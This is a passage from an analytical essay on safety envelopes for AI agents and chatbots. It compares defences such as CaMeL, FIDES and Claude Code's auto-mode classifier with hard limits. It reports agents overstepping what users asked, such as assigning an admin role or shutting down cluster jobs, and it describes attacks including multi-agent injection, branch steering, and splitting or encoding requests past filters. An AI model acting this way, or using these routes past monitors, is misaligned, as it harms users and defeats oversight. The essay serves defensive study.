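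The guarantee weakens as the plan allows more actions. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. The planner wrote a loop with an option for every tool, so the file's contents could determine which tools ran. With policy checks switched off, an attack succeeded using only steps the plan allowed.

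Garby and colleagues also found faults in how CaMeL assigns labels. For example, a program might change a variable only if a bank balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the change happens. If the balance is high, the variable keeps its public label, even though its value reveals something about the balance. An attacker can't write the plan, so exploiting this would probably require a planner that happened to produce such code. CaMeL also treated an untrusted value as trusted once it was inserted into a longer piece of text, which seems easier to do by accident.

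The guarantee can fail when agents delegate to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent queried a database in which the researchers had planted an injection, and a coordinating agent included the resulting summary in its request to a notification agent. The notification agent treated this request as coming from its user, so its planner read the injection and added a step to email an outsider.

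In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents. None succeeded once the agents had one channel for instructions and another for untrusted values.

### Task success and cost

CaMeL completes noticeably fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. The results below come from AgentDojo, the benchmark Shi and colleagues used for Progent. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compare CaMeL's published results with their own test of an unprotected agent. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a new run of CaMeL's released code, and Garby and colleagues reran the banking tasks with and without policy checks.

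| Source | Tasks | Protection | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues | All, with GPT-4o | None | 83.0% | 57.7% |
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues | All, with GPT-4o | CaMeL | 53.6% | 0% |
| *SecureClaw* | All | CaMeL | 29.9% | 0 of 629 |
| Garby and colleagues | Banking, with GPT-5.2 | CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| Garby and colleagues | Banking, with GPT-5.2 | CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |

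CaMeL also uses about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens, according to Debenedetti and colleagues. In the comparison by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, CaMeL completed fewer tasks than the unprotected agent when there was no attack, but more under attack (54.5% versus 50.0%). CaMeL's figure in *SecureClaw* may be low partly because the researchers had to adapt its code to their test setup.

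Garby and colleagues' results suggest that the policies have greater drawbacks than the division into two models. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that the plan would not normally contain, so planning before reading was usually enough to stop the attack. The policies matter mainly for the other 47, where the plan already contains a step that the attacker could redirect. A benchmark with fixed attacks may understate the policies' value, since a real attacker would concentrate on those steps.

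Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object to how such tests measure the usefulness an agent loses under a security policy. The tests count a task as failed if a policy blocks one of its steps, though in practice the agent could ask the user. They also let the unprotected agent act freely, while many real agents ask for permission before consequential actions. The objection is fair, but when a task succeeds because the user approved an exception, its safety depends on whether the user was right to approve it.

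### FIDES: labels without a fixed plan

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, which uses similar labels but lets the planner choose one step at a time. Each piece of data is either trusted or untrusted, and has a set *R* of people who may read it. If *z* combines *x* and *y*, it counts as trusted only if both of them do, and:

*R*(*z*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*)

If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one email and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

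FIDES uses this approach, information-flow control, which is decades old. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or to a quarantined model. It can also read the variable's contents, but every later decision then counts as untrusted.

FIDES has two basic policies. One allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it, and any value that has to be trusted, came from trusted data. The other allows the agent to send data *d* to a set of recipients *N* only if every recipient is allowed to read it (*N* ⊆ *R*(*d*)).

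According to Kolluri and colleagues, tools that send data need to satisfy only one of these policies, so a user can deliberately share confidential data without being prompted again. This relies on the user being the real source of the request. The employee in Anthropic's exercise was not, but FIDES would still treat the prompt as trusted and allow the credentials to be sent.

With policy checks on, no attack in AgentDojo succeeded against FIDES, not counting cases that Costa and colleagues excluded because the benchmark had misjudged them. Without any checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. The table shows how many ordinary tasks each agent completed with GPT-4o.

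| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, with policies | FIDES, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four types, the success rate fell from 84% without policies to 50% with FIDES, compared with 42% for an ordinary agent under the same policies. Some of the loss came from the model rather than the policies, since GPT-4o sometimes confused variable names. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. AgentDojo may also be too easy. On the more open-ended tasks of *AgentDyn* (2026), GPT-4o agents completed far fewer tasks with any of the tested defenses than without one.

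### Asking the user less often

Kolluri and colleagues' system, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES by giving the planner the labels and policies so that it can look for a plan that doesn't break the policies. On AgentDojo, it needed up to 1.9 times fewer human approvals than FIDES, and completed up to 9% more tasks when the researchers allowed none.

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes its label from untrusted to trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. Users may pay more attention to rarer requests, but someone who endorses a malicious email without reading it authorizes every instruction in it rather than just one action. The researchers counted approvals only on harmless tasks and assumed that the user would grant them, so the results don't show how often people would endorse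 an attack.

Garby and colleagues instead let the planner endorse data before it has read anything untrusted. They have computer-checked proofs that the interpreter their agent, Randori, runs on spreads labels correctly, which rules out the kinds of fault they found in CaMeL. With GPT-5.2 and its checks on, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice CaMeL's rate. The comparison somewhat favors Randori because it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies.

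Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The planner had endorsed the file, so the proofs offered no protection. Without endorsement, Randori blocks the attack, but it also can't pay legitimate bills described in a file.

### Who writes the policies

Someone has to decide which recipients the agent may trust and which actions need approval. Willison quotes the CaMeL paper as saying that users have to specify and maintain these policies, and that this is a burden. He has worked on application security for two decades and still finds such rules hard to think through. Most users would probably accept the defaults, or loosen a policy the first time it blocked something they wanted. In a company, an administrator could set the policies instead.

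A policy that blocks an action halfway through a task can also leave the work in a bad state. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by checking CaMeL's plan before it runs. Suppose a security team forbids cutting a computer off from the network without approval. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after a long analysis. CaMeLoT turns the plan into a diagram of every state the plan could pass through and searches for a path that breaks the policy. If it finds one, it describes the path to the planner, which tries to repair the plan.

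CaMeLoT assumes that a loop might repeat any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a plan that would have been safe. The robot shield's enlarged reachable sets have the same drawback. Policies that depend on actual values, such as who may read a particular document, still can't be checked until the plan runs.

### False text and open-ended requests

A plan can run as intended and still deliver false information. In the project example, the stranger's email might contain instructions for the quarantined model to write an empty summary or to report that the project is on schedule. The policy allows the agent to send that summary to the manager because the user asked for one to be sent. A stricter policy could require every message to contain only trusted content, but then the agent could never send a summary of emails from outsiders.

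Requests such as "do the tasks in this email" are harder still, because the planner can't know which tools it needs until something reads the email. Costa and colleagues found that 5% of office tasks, 10% of travel tasks, about 43% of Slack tasks and about 44% of banking tasks in AgentDojo required actions that depended on what the agent read. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed much more often when the user lets the content determine the action instead of naming one. Planning in advance is therefore hardest for the open-ended requests that most need protection.

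FIDES offers a compromise for some of these tasks. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting request in her inbox, the quarantined model can first check for a request and answer only yes or no. An attacker who controls that answer can send the planner only one bit, which is too little to carry an instruction. The attacker might still cause a false calendar entry, but not a bank transfer.

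Agents that operate a computer through its screen have a similar problem, because they normally look at the screen before every click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planner write responses in advance to everything that might appear. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with four for CaMeL on AgentDojo, and the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

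It remained open to an attack that the researchers call branch steering, in which a web page shows a fake cookie notice and the agent clicks it because its plan includes dismissing such notices. A policy is little help here because, unlike a command to send money, a click does different things depending on what is under the pointer, and some of them are harmful.

### Labels and distances

These systems resemble speed and separation monitoring. A label check keeps a stranger's text from influencing a dangerous action, whatever the stranger intended, just as a scanner stops a robot when someone comes too close, whatever the person's reason. Both also cause needless stops. An untrusted label spreads even to harmless data, and the resulting stops give users a reason to mark everything as trusted, just as a scanner's needless stops give workers a reason to shrink its protective field.

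But a scanner measures the distance to a person, while a label depends on someone's decision about whom to trust. If the scanner may be wrong by 5 cm, the designer can add 5 cm to the separation distance, but there is no similar margin to add for a wrong label. If a company labels all mail from employees as trusted and an attacker takes over an employee's account, the system will accept every instruction the attacker sends from it.

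The tests of FIDES avoided this difficulty because Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. No attack succeeded, which shows that the checks work when the labels are right. But a company doesn't have a list of future attacks, so it might still get the labels wrong.

A cautious designer could treat everything except the user's own request as untrusted, which is like assuming that every person near a robot is approaching at full speed. This would block more legitimate work. Software can supply some of the missing evidence about where content came from. For example, it can check whether an email came from the domain in its sender's address, but not whether the account's owner wrote it.

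## Using a second model to judge each action

Plans and labels work best when someone can say in advance which data and actions a task needs. For more open-ended work, developers have mostly relied on permission prompts, which people approve out of habit. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, the classifier, decides whether to approve actions instead of the user. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment with testers. From version 2.1.283, interactive sessions start in auto mode on every subscription plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

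### How auto mode reviews an action

Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: it goes further than the user wanted, makes an honest mistake, follows a prompt injection, or pursues a goal of its own. The company tuned the classifier mainly to catch the first two. For example, a user says "clean up old branches" and the agent starts deleting branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on her own computer.

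Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gives the order in which Claude Code decides:

1. Ordinary software applies any rules that the user or an administrator has written. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow almost any code, such as the standing approvals for Python that many users have created.
2. The software allows actions that only read data, and most edits to files in the project folder.
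3. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier. It first gives a single yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to block when in doubt.
4. If the first answer is to block, the classifier looks at the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
5. If it still blocks the action, the agent learns of the refusal and looks for a safer way to do the job.

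Most actions pass the fast check, so the slower one adds little cost. Its purpose is to correct false alarms.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. Otherwise, the agent could argue that the user had implicitly approved an action, and the classifier might allow the action on that basis. The software also removes tool results from the classifier's input because they can contain prompt injections. CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from its planner for the same reason. A separate filter scans the tool results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

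Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. When it also received the agent's messages and the tool results, it was worse at catching overreach. When it received only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Under the chosen design, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it invented.

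### Mistaking a vague request for consent

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the fast check alone and for the two checks together.

| Test | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions, wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions, missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks, missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slow check can only release actions that the fast check has flagged. So the fast check correctly flagged more than half of the missed overreaching actions, but the slow check then released them.

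Anthropic's account of the errors fits this pattern. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to a force push, which overwrites the shared history. The classifier also sometimes treated approval of one action as permission for a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

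The 17% represents about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed.

Vague requests can make the classifier perform much worse. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the scope or the acceptable risk was not. The agent responded with 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe ones. More than a third of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which did not go through the classifier. Of the 160 actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

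Ji and colleagues say their result reflects a different workload and does not contradict the 17%. That is fair, since they deliberately chose hard cases and Anthropic has changed the classifier since April. But a detection rate measured on one mix of requests is a poor guide to the rate on another, and mixes can differ in how users word their requests.

### Results from August 2026

Anthropic later compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It studied sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, including only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

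The difference is encouraging, but users chose which mode to use, and Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The manual sessions may therefore have included more work that could cause serious harm. The sample also contains only flagged sessions, so neither percentage is a rate for ordinary use.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After seeing some of these attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate across seen and unseen attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on the unseen attacks alone, catching about half of those the old version had missed and missing about 2% of those the old version had caught.

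Anthropic also commissioned the prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested. Trajectory Labs also tested Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Agent | With automatic review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, three models | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

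The zero is mostly evidence about the Claude models, not auto mode. The last column shows that without auto mode, they still resisted all but about two of 2,160 attempts. If the ten repetitions of a scenario tend to end the same way, the test is closer to 72 independent attempts than to 720. An attacker whose scenarios worked 4% of the time would have about a 5% chance of failing in all 72. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the comparison, which might have changed the Codex result.

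Willison wanted more independent confirmation of the figure of zero. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger has reported a working attack on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, and Anthropic replied that auto mode relies on a best-effort classifier and does not guarantee security.

OpenAI's own figures for its reviewer look better than those in the Codex row. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that it caught 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions and 99.3% of synthetic injection cases. The second figure covers three kinds of attack and falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though they judged most of the additional misses not to be serious. They also found that testers could sometimes mislead the reviewer, and they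 don't expect such systems ever to provide firm guarantees.

### Harm that the command doesn't show

Some errors come from missing information rather than bad judgment. The command "make clean" usually deletes files that the computer can rebuild, but a project's Makefile can make it delete anything, including source code. A reviewer that sees only the command can't tell which files it will delete.

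*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs each command in a sandbox with no network access, then gives a reviewing model a short report of what changed. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

In a test where the harm was hidden inside a project's tools, 62.7% of dangerous tasks ended in harm under auto mode's own check. When the researchers replaced that check with Caper and left everything else the same, the figure fell to 6.9%. They ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's, so the 62.7% is better evidence about the design than about the product people use. The report of an action's effects also helped Caper's reviewer avoid needless blocks. On tasks that were identical except that the tool was harmless, the reviewer blocked 61.8% without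 the report and 1% with it.

Caper can only test actions that can be undone, so it can't test a message or a payment by sending it. A program might also behave differently the next time it runs. A model still makes the final judgment, so Caper has a lower error rate but doesn't set a limit on harm.

### Why a detection rate is not a bound

Suppose a classifier blocks a share *d* of dangerous actions, and its decisions are independent. If an agent attempts *n* dangerous actions, the chance that at least one gets through is:

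1 − *d*ⁿ

With *d* at 89%, the chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through is 1 − 0.89¹⁰, or about 69%. Even if the classifier caught 99% of attempts, the chance would be about 10%.

In practice, a classifier's decisions are not independent, because one that misjudges a command will probably misjudge similar ones. This makes runs with no misses and runs with several misses both more likely than the formula suggests. An attacker who changes approach after each refusal could also succeed more often than the formula predicts.

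Auto mode is not a safety envelope, because its classifier can work as designed and still let a dangerous action through. The classifier's detection rate doesn't limit how much damage that action does. Hard limits can fail too, but an agent can't spend more than the balance of a prepaid account as long as the account works correctly.

The classifier's protection also depends on what the user says. To any classifier, the employee who pasted a malicious prompt into Claude Code appeared to have asked for the credentials to be sent. Users can make the check stricter by writing "don't push", and the classifier will then block attempts to publish code changes. But it reads that restriction from the conversation at each check, so the restriction can be lost when the software shortens a long session. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for anyone who needs a firm guarantee.

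Auto mode also has "hard denies", actions such as sending secrets to outsiders that the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request. This removes the problem of mistaken consent, but unlike a sandbox, it still depends on the classifier recognizing that an action is one of these.

After three blocks in a row, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, who may approve the action out of habit and so turn auto mode back on. If the second model detects 89% of dangerous actions, there is about a 30% chance that at least one of the first three dangerous attempts has already succeeded. According to Anthropic's later documentation, unattended sessions no longer shut down after three blocks in a row. They continue without the blocked action, which avoids stopping halfway through a task but lets a misbehaving agent keep trying.

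### The case for automatic review

A classifier can respond to actions that nobody thought to forbid. In one session at Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. In another, Claude tried to shut down processes on about two thousand units of a computing cluster, which would have destroyed training jobs in progress. Auto mode blocked both actions. Well-designed permissions could also have blocked them, but only if someone had anticipated each case.

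Dangerous attempts are also rare in ordinary work, so even an imperfect check can prevent most of the harm. Suppose a company runs 1,000 sessions a day and one of them includes a dangerous action. A check that detects 89% of these actions would reduce the company's incidents from 365 a year to about 40.

Automatic review interrupts people far less often. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's site, that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often. Fewer interruptions remove a common reason for disabling protection. A setup mode that works with the gate open does the same for machine operators. Gusto, a business software company, adopted auto mode because repeated prompts were pushing its engineers toward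 bypassing permission checks altogether.

False alarms could bring that incentive back. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) warns that users who keep getting wrongful refusals may switch a check off or grant broader permissions. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a refusal, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But a false alarm rate of 0.4% would by itself give a session with 26 harmless actions about a 10% chance of a refusal, so the figure doesn't show how many refusals were justified.

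### Combining the classifier with hard limits

A classifier reduces how often harmful actions get through, but it doesn't cap the total damage as a hard limit does. If an agent attempts ten bad payments of $100 each, a check that catches 89% would let through $110 on average. It could still miss all ten and let through $1,000, and further attempts could raise the loss unless the account caps payouts at that amount. Anthropic accordingly describes auto mode as a layer of protection to use inside a sandbox, not as a substitute for one.

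The companies Vorwerck interviewed combine the two in similar ways. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, use their settings to forbid the most dangerous commands. A Gusto engineer leaves auto mode and checks each action himself when he works on live infrastructure. A deny rule like Nuro's blocks a command even if the classifier would allow it, but it may not block a different command with the same effect, so limits on files and credentials are safer.

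The order of the two layers matters. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that in Codex, the agent works inside a sandbox and the reviewer decides only on requests to go beyond it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer route four times and asked the user a question three times.

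This arrangement is efficient, but the sandbox limits only the actions that stay inside it. Once the reviewer approves an exception, the safety of that action depends on the reviewer's accuracy. The same applies to network access in Claude Code, where auto mode sends the sandbox's requests for new internet addresses to the classifier instead of the user. A limit that holds even when the reviewer is wrong therefore has to be set where the reviewer can't make exceptions, such as at the bank.

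## Recognising harms for which no hard limit can be written

A bank can stop an agent from spending more than the balance in its account, but no comparable limit stops a chatbot from giving bad advice. It helps designers to work out which harms a hard limit could cover before they promise that a system is safe whatever people do.

### What an envelope needs

A working safety envelope needs a measurable quantity, a threshold at which that quantity becomes harmful, a bound on what people can do, a monitor that acts in time, and a safe state. A robot arm with a scanner and an agent with a prepaid account have all five.

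| What the envelope needs | Robot arm with a scanner | Agent with a prepaid account |
|---|---|---|
| A measurable quantity | Distance to the nearest person | Dollars spent |
| A threshold tied to harm | The distance at which the robot could still be moving on contact | The loss the owner has chosen to accept |
| A bound on what people can do | They approach at no more than 1.6 m/s | They can't overdraw the account |
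| A monitor fast enough to act | The scanner and controller | The bank, which checks each payment first |
| A safe state | Standstill | The bank refuses, and the money stays where it is |

A safety guarantee has a gap wherever one of the items it depends on is missing. A walking humanoid robot, for example, has no dependable safe state, but engineers can describe that gap and guard against it with barriers. Gaps are harder to close when a chatbot talks to a vulnerable person, when harmless pieces of information become dangerous in combination, or when someone with full authority asks for something harmful.

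### Conversation with a vulnerable person

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, which encouraged users to trust it and spend more time with it. They also allege that it can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourage people to harm themselves or others. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and will keep adding safeguards, though "no system can be perfect".

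The states still have to prove their case, but the harm they allege comes from text alone. ChatGPT would need no credentials or tools to cause it, so limits on files, money and network access would not prevent it.

The easiest thing to measure is how long someone talks to a chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, less social and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores.

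This looks like a dose-response curve, but the participants chose their own dose. Loneliness may have led people to talk longer, rather than the other way round. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one was better or worse than not using one. (Four of the authors worked at OpenAI.)

The results also varied by participant. Those with a stronger tendency to become attached to others were lonelier at the end, and those who had used companion chatbots before were more dependent. A daily limit that suits one person could therefore be too high for another.

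*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a true dose-response study because the researchers controlled how the chatbot behaved. They used a steering vector, an adjustable change to a model's internal activity, to make the chatbot more or less "relationship-seeking". A relationship-seeking chatbot simulates emotion, discloses things about itself and acts as if it were invested in the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions, set from −1 to +1, and asked them to talk to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

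Attachment peaked at a moderate warmth setting of +0.5 and was lower at the warmest setting, +1, so a maximum warmth is hard to use as a safety limit. Reducing a robot's force makes a collision gentler, but turning this chatbot down from +1 to +0.5 would make people more attached to it. The median model released in 2025 was at about +0.28, not far below the peak.

Attachment is also distinct from injury. Over the four weeks, the relationship-seeking versions had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. But they led more people to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which is worrying. Kirk and colleagues estimate one extra case for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional instead of political. Nobody has established how many such cases are acceptable, or how often they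 lead to serious harm.

Better experiments might not settle the question. Researchers can test robot forces on volunteers, but they could not ethically expose suicidal people to an increasingly agreeable chatbot until one of them came to harm. Kirk and colleagues studied the general population under close monitoring, so their study provides little evidence about people in a crisis.

There is also no bound on the listener comparable to a maximum walking speed, and whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on facts that the chatbot doesn't have. Advice to rest and see a doctor on Monday is fine for someone with a cold, but it could kill someone who has chest pain and hasn't mentioned it.

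### A monitor that weakens over time

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards. If harm builds up over a long conversation, these safeguards are weakest when the user most needs them.

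OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the share of satisfactory responses about suicide rose from 77% to 91%, and OpenAI put reliability in longer, more challenging conversations at over 95%. OpenAI has also added safety summaries, which carry signs of risk from one conversation to the next. It reports that with them, safe responses on a newer model improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases.

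These gains matter, but like the detection rate of Claude Code's auto mode, they do not limit how much harm can occur. OpenAI calls recognizing risk that becomes clear only over time "a difficult, long-term challenge". A light curtain can react the moment someone crosses it, but when a delusion grows over three weeks, there may be no single message at which the monitor should have stepped in.

### Whether ending the conversation is safe

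Ending a conversation resembles stopping a robot, but it may leave the person worse off. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants who used a chatbot daily for a week felt less lonely after each session and were significantly less lonely than a control group on four of the seven days. Kirk and colleagues found that people became sadder about conversations ending over a month, mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access.

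A cold reply may also be unsafe. In the study by Fang and colleagues, the neutral voice more often failed to offer support than the engaging one did. Among people who talked to it for longer each day, the neutral voice was associated with less socializing and more problematic use than text was. The researchers suggest that responding too little to an obvious need for support can do harm.

None of these studies tested what happens when a chatbot abruptly cuts off someone in a crisis, so the size of the danger is unknown. But they give good reason not to treat silence as a safe state. Going silent may itself cause harm, just as cutting the power to a robot that needs it to stay upright can make the robot fall.

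Refusing to provide dangerous information is safer than refusing to talk. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to withhold self-harm instructions while responding supportively and directing the person to professional help. For the conversation as a whole, the closest equivalent to a safe state is probably contact with another person. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults nominate a friend, relative or caregiver whom OpenAI may notify if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a problem. This helps only if the user has signed up, the system recognises the danger and the contact responds in time.

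### Information that is harmless in parts

Suppose a company forbids its chatbot from revealing a planned takeover. An employee could still ask which law firm the company has just hired, which city the chief executive is visiting, and why the finance team has canceled its vacations. Each answer is harmless, but together they may reveal the plan.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that filtering text by its meaning can't be guaranteed to keep forbidden information from a determined user. They describe a filter as a rule that passes any text in a permitted set and replaces everything else, for example with a refusal. One of their arguments relies on Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behavior is of a forbidden kind. No filter can therefore recognize every harmful program that a model might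 write. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, which real computers lack, but detecting malicious software is hard in practice too.

Another part of the argument applies to ordinary text of limited length. Suppose a model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code the user specifies, and the filter checks only the result. For any forbidden text *x* and any permitted text *y*, some reversible code turns *x* into *y*. A user who can decode *y* gets the content of *x*, so a filter that judges meaning should block *y* as well. Because this is true of every pair, the filter has to block everything or allow everything. A more accurate filter would not help, because the code is not in the text it checks.

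Splitting a request also works against filters that judge each text correctly. Glukhov and colleagues write a harmful whole as:

*w* = *S*(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ)

Here each *e* is a permitted piece, and *S* is the way the pieces fit together. A user can ask for the pieces in separate conversations and assemble them afterwards. The filter cannot block the assembled whole because it never receives it.

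The argument has limits. The coding proof assumes that the model can follow any coding instruction without mistakes, and that the filter doesn't also examine the request. Glukhov and colleagues did not study methods that examine the model's internal activity, though they doubt that these could provide guarantees. Splitting a request works only for someone who knows how the pieces fit together, and a user who already knows that much may gain little from the model. A proof that filters can't be perfect also doesn't show how often they fail, and a filter that stops most people who are merely curious or impulsive is still worth having.

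Monitoring a chatbot's conversations still does not provide a safety envelope, because there is no unit for the danger of a fact, and any threshold would depend on what the user already knows. People can also spread their questions over several accounts, products and libraries, so a monitor on one chatbot covers only part of what they learn. Refusing is usually a safe state, because withholding a fact leaves the user no better equipped to do harm. But most people who ask for a single piece of the information probably have an ordinary reason, and a cautious filter would refuse them too.

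Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security. A system can trust certain users and sources and restrict what text from any others can influence, much as CaMeL and FIDES do. This protects files and accounts, but it doesn't control what a person does with an answer. It also depends on the trusted users being trustworthy.

### An authorized person with a harmful purpose

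Suppose a finance director who may pay any approved supplier up to $20,000 tells an agent to pay $15,000 to a supplier she secretly owns. The request really does come from her, she is a trusted source, the amount is within the limit, and the agent's credential allows the payment.

A limit on authority can depend on who is asking, what the action is and which permissions apply. All of these can be identical for an honest payment and a fraudulent one, so the limit has to allow both or block both. More detailed permissions help only if the fraud differs from honest work in a way that software can check. The director's purpose, like the secret code in Glukhov and colleagues' argument, is not in the software's input.

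A spending cap limits how much the director can steal, because money can be counted and a bank can hold or refuse a payment without much harm. But the cap has to be high enough for her legitimate work, and she can steal up to that amount. Other abuses cannot be capped this way. A manager with proper access to personnel files could ask an agent to list everyone who has ever complained about him. He needs only one query, and it might look just like preparation for a genuine review.

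A system could require users to give a second model their reason for a request, but they can lie. They can also lie to human reviewers. OpenAI says that when it detects a user planning to harm others, it sends the conversations to a small team and may refer an imminent threat to the police. This can stop people who reveal their plans, but not those who describe them as ordinary work.

A company can also divide the authority, so that one person approves suppliers and another pays them. The software still can't distinguish an honest payment from a dishonest one, but a dishonest director now needs an accomplice, or a colleague who approves without looking. Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts gives reason to worry about the second possibility.

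### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers hope to extend mathematical guarantees far beyond robot arms and bank accounts. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that a safe system should have these components:

- A world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable.
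- A verifier, which checks the AI against the specification, using the world model, and produces a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

Thumm and Althoff's robot shield is a small example. Its world model assumes a person can move in any direction up to a maximum speed, its specification requires the robot to stop before any contact, and its verifier checks whether the reachable sets overlap. Guaranteed safe AI aims to do the same for much more general systems.

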